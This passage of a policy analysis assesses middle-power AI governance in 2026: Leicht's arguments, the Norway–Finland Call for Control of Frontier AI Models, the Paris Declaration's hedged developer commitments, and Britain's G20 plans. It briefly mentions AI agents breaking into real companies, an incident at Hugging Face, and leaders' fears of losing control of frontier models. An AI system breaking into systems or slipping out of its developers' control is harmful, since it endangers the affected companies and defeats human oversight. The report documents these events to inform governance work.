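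The Astralis Foundation's call gives a more hopeful record, including the EU's binding rules for frontier companies and the spread of Britain's institute model. Of these two, only the EU's rules compel developers to do anything. Schwab and colleagues concede that middle powers acting alone can't write treaties that constrain frontier laboratories, but argue that they can build the "operational machinery" around such treaties. Leicht's claim seems right about treaties that Washington opposes. It looks too strong for European law now that the AI Office has made its first requests to developers, though the harder test is still to come.

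Leicht also argues that the conditions that helped the GDPR no longer exist. He thinks a law that uses consumer markets to influence foreign companies works best the first time, while mid-level officials are working out the details and few politicians are watching. AI is now a major political issue, and the US government watches anyone who regulates its technology companies. Leicht doubts that even a Democratic president would welcome more European rules.

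The GDPR drew public attention before it passed. Members of the European Parliament proposed nearly 4,000 amendments amid heavy lobbying, and Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance increased public support for the law. Chatham House argues that attention can help, because alarm over Mythos made policymakers aware of the threat and companies more open to cooperation. In another study, summarised by Schwab and colleagues, Chatham House expects real global coordination only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where countries can build on existing institutions. So attention may make it easier to pass a rule but harder to enforce it against an American company. Canada's tax supports Leicht on the difficulty of enforcement.

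The third claim is that pressure from abroad damages safety work in the United States. Leicht says American advocates already have to deny that they want to import European ideas, and that public plans to constrain the United States from outside make it reject international agreements more firmly. Brookings appears to share some of this concern, since it advises a middle-power coalition to present itself as strengthening supply chains and warns against treating chip equipment as leverage.

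American politics since January suggests that this effect is limited. The White House took up frontier testing after Mythos appeared. Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits, in the same summer that the EU began enforcing its rules. Fear of Mythos evidently outweighed any reluctance to adopt rules associated with Europe. Still, Trump's order in June ruled out licensing, and nobody can tell how much further Congress might have gone without the European association.

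Finally, Leicht argues that the effort should go into safe deployment and resilience at home. He expects criminals to use AI against rich but poorly defended countries early on. He also worries that jobs and income will move to American companies that a middle power can't tax, and that frightened governments may start conflicts. Safety advocates have limited money and staff, so trying to influence California leaves them less time to work on, for example, a hospital's cyber-defences in Lyon.

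Schwab and colleagues reply that middle powers have "already made the pivot" Leicht recommends, since most of their rules concern how people use AI. They see a gap in this approach because such rules usually apply only after someone has misused a system. Chatham House agrees with Leicht that middle powers can't prevent an AI cyber crisis through regulation. But it wants them to prepare together, with the Network sharing threat information and supporting cross-border response teams.

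Washington's June directive raises a problem that Leicht's January essay doesn't address. A country may need Mythos to repair its software before criminals attack it, and the directive took Mythos away. Resilience at home therefore depends partly on access to foreign models. To secure that access, governments need the same leverage that Leicht advised them not to use on regulating developers.

### What Leicht has said since

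Leicht wrote before Mythos, the June directive, the start of European enforcement and the coalition declarations of September and November. But he anticipated the access problem. On 13 May, a month before the directive, he warned on his blog, *Threading the Needle*, that access to frontier AI would soon be "scarce and selective".

In February, *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argued that middle powers could compete in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Leicht's later work has concentrated on how they can secure access to frontier AI. Since the directive, he has estimated that a group of allies could build its own frontier model for about $500 billion over four years, but he doubts that they will. He would prefer them to offer American companies data centres and industrial expertise in exchange for access.

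Caffarra (2026) writes in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* that by October Leicht had also become less sceptical of Europe's plans for industrial AI. In her hostile summary, American companies would build the models and Europe would supply the factories and data. She objects in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026) that bargaining power depends on having alternatives. A factory that has built its systems around one American model can't easily switch, so the developer can later demand better terms whatever the contract says. The same problem would weaken any safety promise a government obtained in such a deal.

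None of this means Leicht has withdrawn his claim that middle powers can't regulate American developers from outside. But he wrote in the January essay that countries in a position of strength might one day influence AI development again. He is also an adviser on the Astralis Foundation's call, which offers about $10 million for work that includes using middle powers' leverage to make AI safer. He may not agree with all of the call, but he evidently doesn't think the question is settled.

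The remaining disagreement is mostly about what governments should ask for. If the Netherlands or South Korea uses its position in the chip supply chain to secure access to models, it has less leverage left to bargain for safety. A government could combine the two in an access agreement that also gives its institute each new model before release. Developers might accept this, since several already have such an arrangement with Britain, but after June they would probably want Washington's approval first.

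## What have the middle-power coalitions of 2026 achieved?

In the autumn of 2026, two groups of governments asked frontier developers for more testing and openness jointly rather than one by one. On 21 September, leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission published a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". On 9 November, a smaller group of governments signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security alongside companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The United States and China have signed neither. The Call's requests go further than the Declaration's, but no company signed it, and the governments in Paris seem to have accepted much softer wording to get the companies' signatures.

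### A call led by Norway and Finland

The Call was partly a response to warnings from inside the industry. In early September Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, warned publicly about how fast AI was developing. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said his government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had announced they were losing control of their products. He was already talking to other leaders ahead of the UN General Assembly.

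Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, then gathered support for three demands, set out in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026):

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
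3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds.

The first signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. By 25 September, 26 countries supported the Call, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), and Komaitis puts the total at more than thirty. Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign at the launch, nor did the United States or China, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Five of the Network's ten members therefore supported the Call from the start: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU.

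The Call uses the word "mandatory" only in the item addressed to companies, though news reports described it as a demand for compulsory testing. A developer could arguably satisfy that item by making tests compulsory under its own policy. Only a law can force an unwilling developer to test, and the item addressed to governments doesn't mention one. Eight of the twenty launch countries belong to the EU, which already requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk. The Call doesn't commit the other twelve to pass a similar law.

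Norwegian experts criticised the Call as toothless, and the professor Morten Goodwin told the broadcaster NRK that it has "no real power" (Eriksen, 2026, *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*). Almost no joint statement has any real power, so it matters more whether the signatories went on to use the Call. They did so at least once, in the Paris Declaration, which lists the Call among the efforts it builds on. Five of the launch countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) signed both.

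### The route through the United Nations

The Call's third demand went further than the UN's own talks that summer. On 6 and 7 July, governments, companies and researchers met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They drew on a preliminary report by an independent scientific panel, which counted more than forty types of AI governance instrument worldwide and described most governance as voluntary and concentrated in companies. The meeting produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives without creating a regulator above national governments, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026).

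Costa Rica proposed "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027 as a modest first goal for this approach. Countries would agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and ways to test models in many languages. AI safety institutes could do much of this work, and the Network has already started on the multilingual testing. Chatham House considers the goal achievable because it is technical and not openly political, but says the Dialogue cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China.

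The UN Security Council met to discuss AI on 23 September, two days after the Call appeared. Unlike the Geneva dialogue, the Council can adopt binding resolutions, but the United States and China can each veto them. The institution that the Call's signatories want to explore might not give any country a veto, but it would still struggle to verify what a developer was doing if the developer's home government refused to admit inspectors.

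### What the developers signed in Paris

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the November talks at the Élysée Palace on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft joined by video. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also joined by video, although his government didn't sign the Paris Call.

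The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. The version the Government of the Netherlands published the next day, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omits Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, without giving a reason. The nine remaining companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia. This list is less impressive than its length suggests, because only Anthropic and OpenAI are clearly frontier developers.

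The developers promised to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but hedged the promise twice in the same sentence, with "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The Declaration doesn't say who decides what is appropriate, which in practice leaves the decision to the developer. It also doesn't require evaluation before release, which was the central point of the Call's first demand.

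The reference to existing arrangements may matter even more than the repeated "appropriate". Anthropic and OpenAI already had arrangements with the American and British institutes, so they can keep their promise by continuing those, without offering anything to the institutes in Tokyo or Ottawa.

Another passage, which looks much stronger, commits the signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This adds little for American developers at the moment, because they must obey the EU's rules in Europe anyway and most other signatory governments have no binding standard for frontier models. But the passage also covers standards that an authority has only "recognized", so Japan or Canada could recognise a voluntary testing standard, perhaps one based on the Network's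 guide, and ask Anthropic and OpenAI to honour the commitment. The companies could refuse without breaking a law, but they would have to explain why their public commitment didn't apply.

The text mentions verification only once, in an opening list of areas where the signatories want quick results. That mention appears in the Dutch version and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), but not in the Canadian version. None of the commitments that follow specifies who would verify what.

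### Which promises are new, and can anyone check them?

The Declaration's promises also look different beside what many of the same companies and governments had agreed before.

| Promise in the Paris Declaration | Earlier version | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Developers support independent evaluation "as appropriate" | Companies agreed to government tests before and after release in 2023 | Very little, since developers judge what is appropriate |
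| Developers disclose abilities, limitations and known risks | California requires a public report on each new frontier model | Whether the report appears and what it covers |
| Developers can shut models down, even in training and internal use | None as explicit in the earlier agreements | Almost nothing without an inspection |
| Signatories publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and a shared repository | The Network has published joint tests, mostly without linking scores to models | Whether the repository exists and who contributes |
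| Signatories share information about serious incidents | The Network's founders promised this in 2024 | Only incidents that become public some other way |
| Governments offer whistleblowers confidential channels | California protects employees who report dangers | Whether each government opens a channel |

The first row gives the most reason for doubt. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Google and Meta agreed to let government agencies test new models before and after release. Out-Law News, a legal news service, lists ten participating countries, including Japan, South Korea, Canada, France and Singapore, as well as the EU. That agreement was clearer than the Paris text about when testing should happen, and more of the leading developers took part. Yet nearly three years later, the institutes in Japan and South Korea had gained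 very little access to unreleased models.

Incident sharing has a similar history. When governments announced the Network at Seoul in May 2024, they said its members would share information about models' abilities and risks and monitor safety incidents, according to the UK government. The Paris signatories "recognize the value" of strengthening such arrangements and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. That is cautious wording after two and a half years and a summer in which AI agents broke into real companies. The Declaration adds one useful idea, sharing "precursor signals" of serious harm. These would presumably include near misses, and neither California's law nor the EU's Code requires anyone to report all of those.

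The shutdown promise is probably the most valuable new commitment because it applies during training and internal use, when most product rules do not yet apply. It plainly covers July's break-in at Hugging Face, which also signed the text, whereas lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act does. But a developer with a shutdown mechanism may still not notice a problem in time to use it. The promise also covers only operations within the developer's control, which excludes models that people have downloaded. For those models, the developers only acknowledge the danger of people removing the safeguards.

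The shared repository would be the easiest commitment to check and the most useful to institutes without early access. J-AISI could see how others had tested a model and choose different tests, and a buyer in Nairobi could compare results. But the signatories promise only "non-sensitive" findings and don't define the term, so a developer could easily argue that an embarrassing result was sensitive. The text also doesn't specify who will run the repository or when it will open.

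The Declaration names the Network once, in the same commitment. The signatories recognise the role that it and similar bodies "can play" in making test methods and results easier to compare and more accessible across regions. This recognition is welcome for a body whose guide was then four months old, but it gives the Network no task, money or access to models. Only four of the Network's ten members (Britain, Canada, France and Japan) signed.

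CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the Declaration lacked force, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared risk limits. Without them, two developers could test for the same danger and reach opposite decisions about release while both kept their promises. Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, adds that it's unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments or how much they can achieve without the two leading AI powers.

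### Who stayed away

Google and Meta did not sign the Declaration in Paris, although both had accepted the 2023 testing arrangements. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer signed it. A government relying on the Declaration alone would therefore have no promise from several of the companies whose models its citizens use.

The European Commission supported the Call but is not listed as a signatory to the Declaration, and neither are Germany, Singapore, Australia or Kenya. The Commission can already demand information from developers and fine them, so it gains little from a promise to cooperate "as appropriate". Kenya has no such powers, so it has more to gain. The Declaration remains open for signature, so some of these governments may still join.

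For years it has been hard to predict whether the United States and China will sign international statements on AI. In May 2024 the United States joined 26 other countries and the EU in a statement on severe risks from frontier AI, including its potential to help with chemical and biological weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. In February 2025 about sixty countries, including China, signed a declaration in Paris that the United States and Britain both refused to sign, according to MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* (2025). A missing signature may therefore reflect the government of the day more than a settled position. A signature is equally weak evidence of lasting support, since a later government can ignore it.

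### Britain's plans for the G20

Britain hopes to bring the two great powers back in. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement while Britain holds the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. After the Paris meeting, the British government confirmed it wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

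Chatham House has published arguments for two different British roles. In October, *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (Chatham House, 2026) argued that other middle powers increasingly saw the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them. In December, *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argued that Britain could use the G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but that it needed the support of the United States and China.

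These roles could easily conflict. A coalition of middle powers can agree on demanding terms among themselves and invite others to join later, as the landmine campaigners did in 1997. The G20, by contrast, works by consensus and includes both great powers, so either could block or dilute a text. If Britain wants American support in 2027, it has a reason not to lead a group that Washington sees as hostile. It would also risk its institute's early access to American models.

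Britain is unusually well placed to talk to all sides. Chatham House pointed out in August that Britain has a strong base in safety research, belongs to the American-led Pax Silica, has channels to both Washington and Beijing, and can reach poorer countries through the Commonwealth. The United States and China might both join a short G20 agreement on reporting incidents or shutting down runaway systems, since neither wants to lose control of its own models. They seem much less likely to agree to let foreign institutes test those models before release.

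### What has happened since November

As of early December, the signatories don't appear to have announced a repository or an alert system. No developer appears to have used the Declaration to offer early access to an institute outside the United States and Britain. But a month is a short time in diplomacy, and the Declaration sets no deadlines.

The clearest follow-up is between two of the signatories, Britain and Norway, whose ministers agreed on 12 November to strengthen cooperation between Britain's AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway. The two bodies would share good practice in testing and exchange knowledge about what advanced models can do, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The statement creates no legal obligations, and the ministers committed only to "explore" the cooperation. Norway could learn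 a lot from AISI's experience, but the agreement doesn't provide it with any models to test.

Norway will also make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Several Nordic and Baltic countries supported the Call from the start, so they could be the first to make a common testing requirement at least partly binding, for example by writing it into their public contracts.

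### Did the developers concede anything?

On an optimistic reading, the coalition drew commitments from frontier developers without the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft made public promises to France, Canada and Japan in a text the US hadn't signed, and accepted a shutdown duty that covers internal use. Signing presumably had some drawback for companies, since Google didn't sign, even though it had agreed to government tests in 2023 and had signed the EU's Code, with reservations. But Google may have had reasons unrelated to the content, such as not wanting to annoy the White House.

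Some people inside the companies may have wanted the pressure. At a meeting in Ottawa in June, a policy advocate just back from California said that people working on frontier models wanted middle powers "to step up to the plate", because they doubted that the American government was acting in good faith. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reported this second-hand account under rules that kept the speaker anonymous, so it can't be checked. A policy adviser at the same meeting said that "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a pause in AI development.

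"Without Washington" also overstates the coalition's independence. At the G7 summit in June, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had called for a US-led coalition, and Carney reportedly agreed that the Americans could lead one. Brookings describes alignment with a framework convened by Washington as the default for middle powers that haven't built their own. Bessent took part in the Paris discussions, and there is no public sign that he tried to stop the companies from signing. The Declaration shows that developers will make promises to other governments when Washington doesn't object, which is much easier than making them against its wishes.

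The sceptical reading is that the developers committed only to what they were already doing. The best evidence for this is the Declaration's wording, which ties independent evaluation to "existing practices and arrangements". Anthropic and OpenAI already published reports on their models and worked with outside evaluators, and six weeks earlier American technology companies had promised Trump outside audits in a voluntary pact. The sceptical reading is much better supported than the optimistic one on testing, especially given how little Japan and South Korea gained from the 2023 agreement. The optimistic reading is stronger on shutdown mechanisms, but only if the companies didn't already have the ones they promised.

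Better evidence would come from changes that the sceptical reading doesn't predict. The simplest would be Anthropic or OpenAI giving an unreleased model to the institute in Japan, Canada or France, none of which has Britain's kind of access. But if Google gave the same institutes the same access at the same time, something other than the Declaration would probably explain it. The same comparison between signatories and non-signatories would help with published safety frameworks. If the signatories add shutdown rules for internal use during 2027 and the others don't, the Declaration becomes a plausible cause.

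The next serious incident will provide another comparison. If a signatory has an accident like OpenAI's in July and warns the French or Japanese government before publishing a blog post, that will be something the existing arrangements didn't achieve.

A conflict with the White House, which asked developers in September to withhold new models from Britain's institute, would be the most revealing test. If the White House asked again and a signatory kept giving the institute access, the coalition's commitment would have held under American pressure. But a signatory that cut off access could say it had promised to support evaluation only "as appropriate".
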